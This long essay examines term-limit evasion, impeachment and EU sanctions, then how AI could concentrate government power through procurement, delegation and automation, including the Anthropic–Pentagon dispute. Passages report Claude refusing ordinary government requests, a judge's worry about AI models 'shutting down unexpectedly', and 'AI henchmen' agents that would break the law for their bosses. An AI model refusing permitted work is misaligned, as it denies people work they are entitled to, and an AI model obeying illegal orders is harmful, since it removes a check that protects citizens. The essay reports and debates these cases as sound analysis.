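Prime ministers rarely face term limits, and even a perfectly enforced limit would have done little in Hungary and Poland, the model cases of executive aggrandizement. Viktor Orbán had already served one term from 1998 to 2002, so a limit of two terms in total would have removed him in 2014, after his party had written a new constitution and chosen most of the Constitutional Court's judges. A limit of two consecutive terms would have let him stay until 2018. In Poland, Jarosław Kaczyński directed the Law and Justice government mostly as party leader, without being prime minister or president, so a limit on either office would not have applied to him.

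### How often presidents evade term limits

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 cases in 106 countries where a presidential term limit was due to take effect between 2000 and August 2018. They covered every such case except those in a few countries that were very small or had unusual arrangements. Serious attempts to get round the limit were made in 60 of these cases, and 40 succeeded.

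| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

Two different rates of evasion come from this study. Versteeg and her co-authors say that at least a third of presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Dixon and Landau, citing the same research, put the rate at roughly 25 percent. They divide the 60 attempts by all 234 limits:

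60 ÷ 234 ≈ 26 percent.

The higher rate leaves out presidents who did not reach the end of their last permitted term, for example because they lost an election or resigned. Since 60 attempts make up a third, about 180 presidents must have reached it. The higher rate is more useful for predicting what a president will do when the limit arrives, and the lower one for estimating how often a limit leads to conflict. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached the end tried to stay in office.

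None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a term limit is so clear that anyone can tell when a president has broken it. China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it. But in 2018 it amended the constitution to let Xi Jinping serve more than two terms as president, although hardly anyone in China could have stopped him from staying in office.

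Courts did little to enforce term limits. Only Colombia's 2010 ruling against Álvaro Uribe stopped an attempt to evade them. Niger's Constitutional Court tried to stop another but failed. Courts more often helped the president, and they played some part in 30 percent of the successful evasions.

Popular resistance stopped most of the amendments that failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. An attempt to amend a term limit is easy to see and gives parties, unions, students and churches a common cause, whereas few people would march against a change in how a country appoints its auditors. The comparison with courts is slightly unfair to courts, because presidents may avoid methods that an independent court would block, and attempts that were never made can't be counted.

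The number of attempts to evade term limits also understates what the limits achieve, because many presidents leave on time without dispute. Dixon and Landau cite research on Africa by Daniel Posner and Daniel Young. In the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, 70 to 75 percent of African leaders who left office did so involuntarily, for example through a coup or assassination. Between 2000 and 2005, after most of the continent had adopted term limits, only 19 percent did. Of the seventeen leaders who left voluntarily in those years, nine had reached their limit. Democracy was also spreading for other reasons, so term limits don't explain the whole change.

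Evading term limits may also make violence more likely. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023) links evasion to more autocracy, corruption, conflict and coups. But weak institutions could explain both evasion and coups.

### Impeachment and disqualification

Impeachment removes an officeholder for misconduct before the term ends. It usually starts in parliament and often needs a large majority, so a president can survive by keeping a little over a third of the members loyal. Disqualification bars a person from future elections, and in many countries a court can order it without parliament's consent.

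South Korea removed President Yoon Suk Yeol about four months after he declared martial law. His decree, issued late on 3 December 2024, banned political activity, and he sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 of its 300 members had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. An impeachment vote on 7 December failed because most of his party walked out. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him, including at least twelve from his own party. The Constitutional Court's eight judges voted unanimously to remove him on 4 April 2025.

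Even in this case, removal nearly failed. Removing a president takes the votes of six constitutional judges, and only six of the nine seats were filled when the Assembly impeached Yoon, so a single dissent could have saved him. The acting president refused to fill the vacancies, so the Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two judges. In its judgment, the court also credited the citizens who gathered outside the Assembly and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. If the soldiers and police had obeyed more energetically, the members might not have been able to vote.

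In Brazil, voters removed Jair Bolsonaro before the courts acted against him. He narrowly lost the October 2022 election. In June 2023 the Superior Electoral Court voted five to two to bar him from running until 2030. The case concerned a July 2022 meeting, broadcast on state television, at which he attacked Brazil's voting system in front of foreign ambassadors. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in power and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison.

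While Bolsonaro was in office, people filed more than a hundred requests to impeach him. In Brazil, the speaker of the lower house decides whether such a request goes forward, and none did. Brazil's tools stopped Bolsonaro from returning to office but did not remove him during his term. The disqualification worked much like an early party ban, except that it applied to one person and left the party free to nominate someone else.

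In both cases, prosecutors could point to specific acts on specific dates, namely what Yoon did on the night of 3 December and what Bolsonaro told the ambassadors on 18 July. Members of Yoon's own party could also see that he had gone too far, and some voted against him. Slow consolidation is much harder to prosecute. In Hungary, prosecutors would have had trouble naming the day the government broke the rules, since parliament had passed most of the government's measures by the required majority.

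Timing also mattered. Bolsonaro appointed only two of the eleven judges on Brazil's Supreme Court during his four years as president, and Yoon did not control the National Assembly. A president who first spends ten years winning over judges and legislators may never have to do anything as crude as declaring martial law. If that president does, the judges and legislators who could respond may no longer be independent.

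Legislatures can also abuse impeachment. Paraguay's Congress impeached and removed President Fernando Lugo in about a day in June 2012, giving his lawyers two hours to present his defence. Making impeachment easier would help parliaments stop dangerous presidents, but hostile majorities could also use it to remove weak ones.

### Rights for the opposition

Ginsburg and Huq prefer opposition rights to party bans. The government's majority cannot remove these rights by an ordinary vote. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can take a statute to the Constitutional Court and can also force a committee of inquiry. Tunisia's 2014 constitution reserved the chair of parliament's finance committee for the opposition.

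Opposition rights, such as the right to open an inquiry, work better than impeachment against a slow consolidation of power, because the opposition can use them against a single small step without proving that the government is dangerous or obtaining a supermajority. An inquiry into one procurement contract or one appointment can go ahead while the wider pattern is still unclear. It cannot reverse the decision, but it can make the facts public before the next election.

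These rights are of little use to an opposition too small to invoke them. From 2013 to 2017, Germany's two opposition parties held 127 of 631 seats, about a fifth. The governing parties agreed to let 120 members demand an inquiry but did not lower the threshold for taking a statute to court. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law did not require them to. A government that wins two thirds of the seats, as Hungary's did in 2010, can also abolish such rights by amending the constitution.

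The opposition's rights also depend on a functioning parliament. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament in July 2021, and the opposition could no longer use its powers there. He replaced the constitution the following year.

### European Union sanctions

Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, the member states can suspend the voting rights of a government that breaches the European Union's basic values. The suspension applies in the Council, where national ministers adopt EU law. The leaders of all the other member states must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent.

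Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows member states to suspend another member's voting rights in the Council. A government can't stop this by capturing its own constitutional court, but it can be protected by a single friendly government, because sanctions require a unanimous finding by the other member states. The European Commission opened the preliminary stage against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. The Polish and Hungarian governments each promised to veto sanctions against the other, and neither country lost its voting rights.

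This tool may not protect democracy inside the member state. Feisel describes two views of its purpose. Some scholars see the Union as an additional safeguard for national democracies. Others, including Müller, point out that taking away a government's vote in the Council does nothing to restore a national court. They see the sanction as protecting the Union's own decisions from an illiberal government, much as democratic parties may refuse to work with an extremist one.

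Financial penalties have been easier to impose. In October 2021 the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay one million euros a day until it suspended its disciplinary chamber for judges. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber the following year. In December 2022 the member states froze about 6.3 billion euros of Hungary's EU funds under a newer rule that does not require unanimity.

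Financial pressure from the European Union gives a government a reason to bargain, but not necessarily to restore the checks it removed. Poland replaced its disciplinary chamber for judges with another body, and critics doubted that the new body was independent either. The pressure also works only on countries that receive a lot of money from the Union and want to stay in it.

### Whether constitutional rules change leaders' behaviour

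Gutmann and Voigt looked for a general pattern in 1,262 periods of leadership in 157 countries between 1950 and 2015, whereas case studies tend to concentrate on dramatic successes and failures. They used a V-Dem rating in which experts judge how far members of the executive respect the constitution. For each leader, they compared the rating in the year before the leader took office with that in the year before the leader left. They recorded any improvement as no change because they wanted to know only whether constitutional rules prevent decline.

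They then tested eleven kinds of constitutional provision, including unamendable clauses, term limits, the power to issue decrees, judicial independence and freedom of the press. Most had no clear relationship with the outcome. There were a few exceptions:

- Presidents were more likely than other democratic leaders to reduce respect for the constitution, but only where the courts lacked independence.
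- Respect declined more where the constitution guaranteed the right to form political parties.
- In richer countries, constitutions with an unamendable clause went with less decline, while those that guaranteed a free press went with more.
- A head of state's power to issue decrees went with more decline where courts were weak, where democracy was less than ten years old, or where the leader had taken power irregularly.

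Gutmann and Voigt suggest that extremists may exploit the right to form parties, which would support militant democracy in its older sense. One correlation is weak evidence for this, since countries that have suffered under dictators may be more likely both to write such rights into their constitutions and to suffer again. Some of the exceptions also appeared only after the researchers divided the data into smaller groups, and examining more groups makes a chance pattern more likely.

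The mostly negative result is not conclusive either. The study counted all unamendable clauses alike, whether they protected a term limit or the national flag. It also included dictators, and the largest decline in the data took place under General Juan Velasco, who seized power in Peru in a coup in 1968. A rule that restrains elected leaders but not generals could look useless when the data combine the two.

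A bigger problem for studying executive aggrandizement is that Gutmann and Voigt measured whether leaders obeyed the constitution. A government with enough votes can rewrite the constitution and then obey it, so it could weaken every check on its power without scoring badly. The study is therefore better evidence about lawbreaking than about the lawful steps that worry critics of militant democracy.

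There is little other evidence. In October 2023, Manenschijn and two colleagues searched for research on whether constitutional safeguards work and found about 900 studies. Only about 100 used evidence to test a safeguard's effect on democratic erosion, and about 30 of those were quantitative and peer-reviewed. The researchers later added some studies the search had missed. People who recommend a particular clause to a country drafting a constitution therefore rely largely on case studies and plausible reasoning.

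### How the governments of Poland and Hungary lost power

Eijkelenberg thinks that legal safeguards are the wrong focus, since voters did far more than courts to remove the illiberal governments of Poland and Hungary. These governments claimed to speak for the people, so a court ruling against them only gave them another elite to attack, whereas an election defeat took away their main source of legitimacy.

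In Poland, Law and Justice came first in the October 2023 election with 35 percent of the vote but won only 194 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Three opposition groups together won 248 and formed a government under Donald Tusk. Turnout was about 74 percent, the highest in any parliamentary election since the end of communism.

Fidesz lost the Hungarian election of April 2026 after sixteen years in power. The winner, Tisza, was led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had broken with the government two years earlier. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, which takes at least 133 of the 199 seats. Fidesz had rigged the electoral rules to give extra seats to the largest party, which helped Fidesz until Tisza overtook it and then helped Tisza.

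Eijkelenberg also argues that legal safeguards can add to the problem, because sending more political questions to judges gives parties more reason to fight for control of the courts. He criticises supporters of militant constitutionalism for showing little interest in why people vote for illiberal parties, and says they treat the symptoms at best. Caruso and Stambulski partly agree. They warn that court rulings can confirm populist complaints about elites, and that courts may be unable to succeed without active support from citizens.

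Defenders of legal safeguards can reply that the opposition can win only while elections are still winnable, and that courts may keep them winnable by slowing a government down. In October 2018, the European Court of Justice ordered Poland to reinstate Supreme Court judges whom a new retirement age had forced out, and Poland complied. The order made the takeover of the court slower and harder, though it did not secure the court's independence permanently. The governing party, Law and Justice, had not completed the takeover when it faced voters in 2023.

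Some of the delay came from outside the courts. In December 2021, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, vetoed a media law that could have forced the American owner of TVN, Poland's largest independent broadcaster, to sell its controlling stake. The United States had lobbied against the law. TVN was still outside the government's control when the opposition campaigned in 2023.

The reply is weaker for Hungary, where Fidesz had chosen most of the constitutional judges by 2013 and still lost to Tisza in 2026. That loss suggests domestic courts were not essential to keeping elections winnable. Legal protection from outside the country may have helped. The European Parliament, of which Magyar was a member, refused in October 2025 to lift his immunity from several Hungarian prosecutions. He also campaigned on recovering the frozen EU funds, which made a legal sanction an election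 issue. Nobody can say how many votes either of these won him, and Hungary's weak economy and a series of scandals gave voters other reasons to want change.

One would expect elections to look effective in Poland and Hungary, because the authorities in both countries counted the votes honestly and the losers left office. But in Venezuela in July 2024, the electoral authority declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition had collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and they showed its candidate winning by about two to one. The Supreme Court, which Maduro's allies controlled, confirmed his victory.

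## How AI can concentrate power in a government through procurement, delegation and automation

Venezuela's opposition had its tally sheets because staff at thousands of polling stations printed them and party witnesses carried copies away. Maduro's allies did not control everyone who worked on election day. All governments depend on large numbers of ordinary employees, and AI could reduce that dependence. Without amending the constitution, a government can buy a system, let it make decisions that officials used to make, or have it do the work of people who might have refused.

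### Why bureaucracies check leaders

In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred supporters of President Richard Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters showed the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, so Walters locked it in his safe. No court or legislature had to step in, because Walters didn't carry out the request.

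Officials can also leak, delay or object. Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, passed information about the Watergate investigation to the Washington Post. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy left their posts rather than dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Nixon. Robert Bork, the next official in line, dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals alarmed the public, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

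Officials usually do not resist a leader, but the leader cannot keep track of them all. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the real limit on American presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional. No president can supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees, who may stall, misread their instructions or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

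A government's dependence on officials to carry out its orders is a crude check on its power. It slows good policies as well as bad ones, and officials have carried out terrible orders, as when the US Army removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast in 1942. But even a leader with a huge majority needs officials, so this check restrains the people whom party bans and eternity clauses tend to miss. Loewenstein counted loyal soldiers and officials among democracy's defences because he feared that disloyal ones would help extremists. When a government is expanding its own power, however, the officials who stand in its way are those more loyal to the law than to the government.

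### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

In a lecture in October 2025, Rozenshtein described five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. The first four expand what a president can do, and the fifth gives the president more control over how the rest of the executive branch does its work. He thought that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough for all five.

Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. AI gives foreign attackers new ways to hit power grids, banks and water systems, and a president can answer each attack by declaring an emergency. He expects the surveillance set up after an attack to outlast it, so that each emergency leaves the president better equipped for the next. Congress moves too slowly to stop this, secrecy hides the details, and courts usually defer to the president.

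Some of this happens without AI, and AI would make an old problem worse. Rozenshtein says emergencies used to be rare and temporary, but notes that more than 40 declared national emergencies were in force when he spoke. Courts do not always defer to the government, however. He cites the tariffs that President Donald Trump imposed under a 1977 emergency law, but the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the law does not authorise tariffs.

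Rozenshtein calls the next mechanism perfect enforcement. Police and prosecutors have never been able to pursue every offence, and legislators set penalties knowing this. If an offence carries a $1,000 fine and the authorities catch one offender in a hundred, each offence costs the offender $10 on average. If an AI system catches every offender, the average rises to $1,000, although no legislator has voted for a harsher law. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and issues orders that immigration officers simply follow.

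An incumbent would probably gain more from having complete records on everybody and enforcing the law only against opponents than from enforcing it against everybody. American courts rarely review a decision not to prosecute, so the president's friends could go unpunished.

The third mechanism is information dominance, in which a government uses AI to influence what citizens see. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, but until recently the cost of staff limited how much it could produce. Rozenshtein imagines a president in a scandal using AI to send every voter a different defence. A parent in Ohio might read that the investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads that it violates due process. He cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies.

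Information dominance is the least certain of the five mechanisms. Sending more messages does not necessarily persuade more people, so Rozenshtein goes too far when he says that information dominance would make resistance to the others impossible. In his scenario, the president also gets social media companies to hide news of congressional hearings. The government's freedom to speak would not cover threats to those companies, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech.

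The fourth is the "double black box", a term Rozenshtein takes from the law professor Ashley Deeks. Even an AI system's designers can't fully explain its decisions, and when an intelligence agency or the military uses the system, official secrecy also hides it from outsiders. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a military AI system detects an intrusion into the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables foreign military networks within three minutes, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN.

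The president in this scenario had no part in the attack and learns of it over breakfast. So secrecy and speed free the executive branch from Congress and the courts, but they do not necessarily give the president more control. The people who decided in advance when the system could launch a counterattack have the most control over it.

The fifth mechanism would give control back to the president. Many American lawyers hold that the constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's direction, a view known as the unitary executive theory. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such control possible in practice for the first time. Developers would train a system on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want on matters the president had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. Officials would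 have to check their decisions with the system. White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct it.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Rozenshtein, Jack Goldsmith doubts that such an "oracle" would work within three to five years. He cites a US attack on a boat in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thinks Trump would have wanted it, as long as it brought no bad publicity. If they cannot agree on what the president wanted in such a prominent case, it is hard to say what the system should learn from it. Goldsmith also points out that officials discover new facts by arguing with one another, and that a sensible president might prefer the judgment of a well-chosen secretary of state.

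Rozenshtein replies that the system only has to represent the president better than the current bureaucracy does, particularly on minor matters that no political appointee is watching. He also retreats to a smaller claim, which is much easier to defend, that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would be very important. When they spoke, he said that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could do about fifteen minutes of work at most. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

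### Procurement as policy

When a government agency buys an AI system, the procurement contract can determine what the agency may use the system for, which databases it can access, who may inspect its records and who may change it. An official can settle these matters by signing the contract, without the legislative debate and vote that a law on them would require.

Contract terms matter most where the law permits something that used to be impractical. US agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers, although since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling they have generally needed a warrant to demand such records from a phone company. Few analysts could have made sense of data on millions of people by hand, but an AI system can combine it with other records and summarise each person's movements. The agency may do this as soon as it has the system if the contract permits every lawful use,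 but it has to renegotiate or find another supplier if the contract rules out mass surveillance.

Choosing a supplier is also a policy decision, because companies train their models to refuse different things. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, an agency can run the model on its own computers and the developer can't withdraw it. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped the government from using its open model Llama to monitor federal employees.

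### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over such terms with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute.

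In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the Department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force.

That autumn the Department wanted to put Claude on its new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every Department contract for AI services. This policy governs how the country's largest employer may use AI, but Congress did not vote on it.

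Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI had made forms of it possible that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

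Hegseth argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier who forbids lawful uses has a veto over operations. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

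Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for departments such as Defense. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. In a memo written the day before, under secretary Emil Michael had called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

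A supply-chain risk designation lets the Department exclude a supplier because someone might sabotage or subvert its product. Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" may do this, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk from "any person" and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there as well as in San Francisco.

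In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the older statute's definition of a risk. The government had first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. It dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it could not change, shut down or observe a model already running on the Department's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, and that the Department could no longer trust the company.

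The D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude not to do certain things, and that this had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a current military operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. He rejected the free-speech claim because the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

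The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

The two courts saw the evidence very differently. Lin found that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation while talking to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

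Katsas held that the 2018 act covers the risk from restrictions a supplier builds in openly, as well as the risk of sabotage, so he did not need to find that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Little here suggests that it would. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of this ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

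The Department has a better argument than sabotage, which Joel Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He writes that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask what a usage policy means. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to buy from another supplier, but not to ban other companies from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The government's lawyers did not defend a ban that broad. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department.

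On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the administration can't enforce the government-wide ban or the boycott by contractors.

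Even if Anthropic won both lawsuits, its two limits would not return. Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier, and neither lawsuit challenged the "any lawful use" policy. The Department can buy from a company that accepts the clause, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The limits were also weaker than the dispute suggests, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Department used Claude. It would probably have learned of a violation only if an official had told someone.

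### Delegation and who writes the instructions

Delegation means handing a decision or task to another person, body or machine while formally keeping responsibility for it. Suppose a caseworker is legally responsible for deciding disability claims, and her agency gives her an AI system that reads each file and recommends an answer. If she has to review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each, and she will accept nearly all of them. Her name is still on the letters, although she rarely uses her legal power to disagree.

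The person who writes the system's instructions now has more influence over outcomes than she does. If that person adds a line telling the system to reject claims that are missing a document, instead of asking for it, thousands of people may lose their benefits the next day. Without the system, the agency would have had to send the new rule to every caseworker. Some would have objected or quietly ignored it, and one might have sent it to a journalist.

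Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that automation can concentrate power in a government without advanced AI. From 2015 the government used a simple calculation to identify suspected welfare overpayments. It spread a person's annual income, taken from tax office records, evenly over the year and demanded money back if the result did not match the income the person had reported every two weeks. This produced false debts for people with irregular work, and recipients had to prove the calculation wrong. Parliament had not changed the rules on who owed money. The government conceded in 2019 that such a debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to repay about A$721 million.

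Language models make such changes easier because an operator can alter a model's behaviour by editing plain-language instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. That one edit affected users everywhere, and people noticed it only because it was so clumsy. A small change in how a benefits system weighs evidence could go unnoticed for much longer.

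Delegation does not always move control to the head of government. A minister, a technical office or a contractor may write the instructions, and the leader may know as little about them as the caseworker does. Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism depends on the White House writing or approving the instructions. He thinks a president would most want this control over individual decisions about benefits, immigration and import fees, which he guesses make up about 99 percent of what the executive branch does.

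### Automation and the need for cooperation

Automation means having machines do work that officials, soldiers or employees did. The most serious worry is that a ruler with enough obedient AI agents would no longer need many people's cooperation. In South Korea, soldiers and police carried out Yoon's orders half-heartedly. Machines that followed those orders to the letter might have kept legislators out of the chamber.

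Replacing people also makes secrets easier to keep. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, 20 people can do work that used to take 2,000. Suppose each person who knows of an illegal operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent with 2,000 people,

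1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent with 20.

Real people influence one another, and a leader can choose the last 20 for their loyalty, which would lower the second figure further. The leader would not have to threaten or persuade the other 1,980, because they would no longer be there.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law for whoever they work for. A human henchman can fear prison or have a conscience, and can testify against the boss later. An AI agent does not fear prison, and it refuses illegal orders only if its developers have trained it to.

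Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth and do most of its government's work, the state loses little by ignoring its citizens. Citizens could gradually lose their influence without anyone planning it, as each ministry and company automates for ordinary reasons such as saving money or keeping up with a rival.

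The argument explains well why some rulers can neglect their people, as those who rely on oil revenue often do. But norms and institutions matter too. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast is therefore more worrying for countries whose governments are already weakening the courts and the press.

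AI models may also refuse orders. Katsas worried that Claude's training might stop it from doing what the military asked, and a model trained to reject illegal orders could reject them in every office at once. But a government that chooses its suppliers can avoid models that refuse too much, or train its own. Employees who refuse are harder to remove, because the government would have to find and replace thousands of people.

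Automation also makes a government dependent on the companies that supply its AI systems. Trump gave the Defense Department six months to stop using Claude because the department could not stop immediately. A few companies may then gain some of the power that thousands of employees used to have to obstruct the government.

### What governments already do with AI

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. The combined 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses when first released, and by April 2026 the reported total was 3,611. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied eleven agencies and found that their uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

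These counts are a poor measure of power, because a tool that summarises meetings and a system that helps decide whom to investigate each count as one use. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department's individual uses and those of the intelligence agencies, where Rozenshtein expects the least oversight.

Procurement is the best documented of the three routes, because court records show how the Defense Department made its policy and what it did to a supplier that refused. Robodebt is firm evidence that delegating decisions to a simple formula can change how a government treats people without a new law. Automation has cut the number of people needed for particular tasks, such as analysing video, but no government has yet shown that it can do without the cooperation of most of its officials and soldiers.

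There is some evidence for Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism, but less than his lecture suggests. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by Trump, asked federal employees to describe what they had done that week. In the lecture, Rozenshtein stated as fact that the team used AI to judge whether the employees' work was essential. In the later interview with Goldsmith, he said he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the team had got. The presidential oracle, the visa system and the counterattack are scenarios he made up to explain what AI could do.

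### The case for automating government

Many people would be better off if officials had less discretion. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and 88 percent before another. Software that applied the same standard to everyone could end such differences. Rozenshtein, who does not oppose AI in government, also expects it to bring faster service, better compliance with the law and less bias.

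Automated decisions can also be easier to trace. A system can record its instructions and inputs, whereas a caseworker may not remember, or may not admit, why she refused a claim. Robodebt's false debts all came from the same method, so once the government had admitted that one was unlawful, it could hardly defend the others. Hundreds of thousands of separate misjudgments by officials would have been much harder to correct.

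Supporters of a strong presidency also have a democratic argument. Voters elect the president, not civil servants, so an official who quietly ignores a lawful order overrides the voters' choice. Walters was right to lock Nixon's list in his safe, but another official could do the same with an order to inspect polluting factories. Rozenshtein rejects the argument that being elected by the whole nation entitles the president to control everything, and suggests that independent officials may help prevent tyranny. That is a good reason to protect officials who refuse illegal orders, but a much weaker one for protecting unintended delays, which make up a large part of the friction he describes.

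These benefits of automation depend on who can read the records and who can change the instructions. If courts, auditors and the opposition can see both the records and the instructions, they may understand an automated agency better than they understood a human one. If only the executive can see them, it can use the same system to change policy everywhere at once without outsiders noticing. The Anthropic dispute does little to ease this concern, since it was about what the Department may do with AI, not who may check its use.

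Automation could also make a government's policies easier to reverse. Poland's new government in 2023 faced judges it could not remove, but a new government can replace an automated system's instructions on its first day. It would also inherit a system that does whatever its instructions require, and it might not want to give that system up.

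## Whether any militant tool reaches a government that consolidates through AI

A thought experiment can test whether power gathered through AI lies entirely beyond militant democracy's reach. Suppose a German federal ministry has 5,000 enforcement officers who check businesses' records, choose which businesses to investigate and order those that break the rules to close. The minister replaces the officers with AI agents and writes the agents' instructions. This happens without a new statute, a change to the budget's lines or a constitutional amendment.

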